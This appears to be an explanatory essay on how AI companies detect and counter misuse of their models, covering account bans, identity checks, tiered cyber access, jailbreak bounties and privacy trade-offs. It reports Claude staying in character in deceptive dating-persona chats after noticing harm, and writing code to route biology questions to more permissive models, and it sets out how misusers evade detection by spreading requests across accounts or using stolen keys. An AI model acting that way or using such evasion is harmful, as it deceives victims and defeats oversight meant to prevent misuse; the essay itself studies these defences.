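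Platforms share databases of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known child abuse and terrorist images and videos. Uploaders can't avoid a match by rewording the caption or hashtags, but hash matching finds only copies of material that someone has already identified. Language models usually write a new answer each time, so this method has little to match.

People who run coordinated accounts know that platforms look for them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to edit its work reports. One report recommended using backup accounts and keeping activities separate so that Facebook wouldn't detect the coordination. OpenAI banned the group, along with a second one linked to a network of X accounts. X appears to have independently suspended the accounts in that network that OpenAI checked.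 Most of the posts had received little or no response.

### Patterns across conversations

Some misuse of language models can't be detected from any single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. In two weeks the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid for messages believing the service was fully human. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, so even a model that judged each conversation perfectly would often have had no reason to refuse. In a few conversations Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

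Anthropic looks for such operations by checking for irregular activity and for signs that accounts belong to the same network. One account that wrote a grant application for research on poxviruses turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its operator used the same proxy servers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

Account-level detection can still depend partly on wording, because a text classifier may provide the first lead. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the application to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

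### How much the bans achieve

Both companies publish counts of the misuse they catch. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. Neither figure shows what share of misuse the companies detect, because nobody knows the total.

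Banned users often come back. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The operator also began sending biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for routing these questions because the request described it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

Anthropic reports a similar pattern in distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. It says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts for this and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned them. OpenAI's 2025 report also describes a returning influence operation, probably from Russia. A determined user therefore seems able to replace an ordinary AI account quickly, which makes it more like a spammer's domain name than a merchant account.

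Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Levchenko and colleagues could test the spam business by buying from it, but outsiders can't inspect private conversations or banned accounts. Some individual cases have outside support. Anthropic notes, for example, that Microsoft published its own report on a hotel Wi-Fi attack that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Anthropic also publishes reports on enforcement and complaints under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but it writes them itself, and they cover only some features of Claude.ai.

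### Identity checks and tiered access

An identity check can make an account harder to replace. Anthropic may require one when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check but doesn't say how many have failed.

Companies also use identity to decide how much a model may help. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 (for the public) and Mythos 5.2 (for vetted users) as one model with different safeguards, as their predecessors were. The same request can therefore get different answers depending on who sends it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

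| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | None |

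Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without recognized credentials needs two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, among other things. These requirements make a new identity slow to acquire, as a bank's checks on a merchant do.

Criminals can avoid the checks by stealing access from someone who has passed them. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. This is presumably part of why the program has required members to replace such keys at least every seven days, and why it will stop accepting long-lived keys, even at the lowest level, from December 15, 2026.

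OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved security companies can now use GPT-5.5 under this scheme in the products they sell.

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report, a distillation campaign, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is the best evidence that restricted access works, but the report includes only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish, and some attackers had moved to weaker models. In its account of the program, Anthropic doesn't say how often approved users misuse their access.

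### Reported bypasses and shared leads

A bounty gives people who find a jailbreak and don't plan to use it a reason to report it. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also promised a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many valid reports it has received. It has committed to telling the US government about significant jailbreaks and letting officials test the fixes, but the public can't use this to measure the results either.

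Companies also exchange leads, because one operation may use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. The dating studio used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the companies concerned.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a Cambodian group that was using ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. But the companies describe such exchanges case by case and don't say how many lead to bans. Sharing is more advanced in email, where mail servers can automatically check every message against shared blacklists.

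### Few requests, small payments and no account

Monitoring works best against people who need to make many requests. Suppose each request has a 0.1% chance of revealing an account's purpose. The chance of detection is 99.3% after 5,000 requests (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), but 4.9% after 50. Someone who spreads 5,000 requests evenly over 100 accounts will lose about five of them, unless the company can link the accounts.

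Distillers and scammers are therefore easier to find than someone who wants one dangerous answer. A ban may also come too late, because the user keeps whatever the model has already provided. A novice who needs help with every step of building a weapon is more exposed to detection and bans.

Payment is also a weaker point of control than it was for spam. Spam sellers had to collect money from thousands of strangers, and an investigator could trace their bank by placing an order. An AI user instead pays the AI company, usually a small amount, and may use a stolen card.

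Resellers resemble the spam programs more closely, because they need paying customers and a steady supply of accounts. Several resellers may also depend on the same infrastructure. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators might be able to buy access from resellers and trace the accounts behind it, much as brand owners did with counterfeit goods.

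These detection methods don't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run it on their own machines without an account that a company could watch or close. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes Chinese models with downloadable weights. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

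Anthropic is trying to help defenders fix security flaws before such models spread. Project Glasswing gives selected organizations early access to its most capable models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. These efforts could reduce the damage from hacking with unmonitored models, but they don't address other misuse, such as weapons or scams.

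### Privacy and access for researchers

Companies have to store conversations temporarily to find patterns across them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for storing data for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. Many business customers objected, especially in regulated industries. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the research firm Forrester also raised the concern that the government might be able to see stored data. It based this on a White House order about sharing models before release, which is different from sharing customers' conversations.

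Anthropic's new system lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Software checks the data for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't have to read it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a system that monitors for misuse without retaining prompts or answers.

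Sending warnings to the customer should help a bank whose access key has been stolen, but it would do much less if the customer were the one misusing the model. That risk is real, since the biology platform hid its users' requests behind a service that retained no data. Limiting the new system to eligible organizations, as Anthropic does, should reduce that risk. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible organizations use Fable 5.2 internally with no data retention.

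Account controls can also shut out people who mean no harm. Anthropic says the people in its biology cases were working scientists and doesn't claim any of them intended harm. It banned at least some of them for using Claude from unsupported countries. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

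Anthropic replies that such cases can't be judged from the text alone, since the same research can lead to a medicine or a weapon, so it thinks access to the most advanced biology help should depend on who the user is and where they work. That gives the company a lot of power over research. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the same point about security, where AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

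Both companies have since widened access. Anthropic's program now accepts independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. But individuals can get only the lowest level of access, so an independent researcher who needs Claude to develop exploits must join or form an organization that qualifies.
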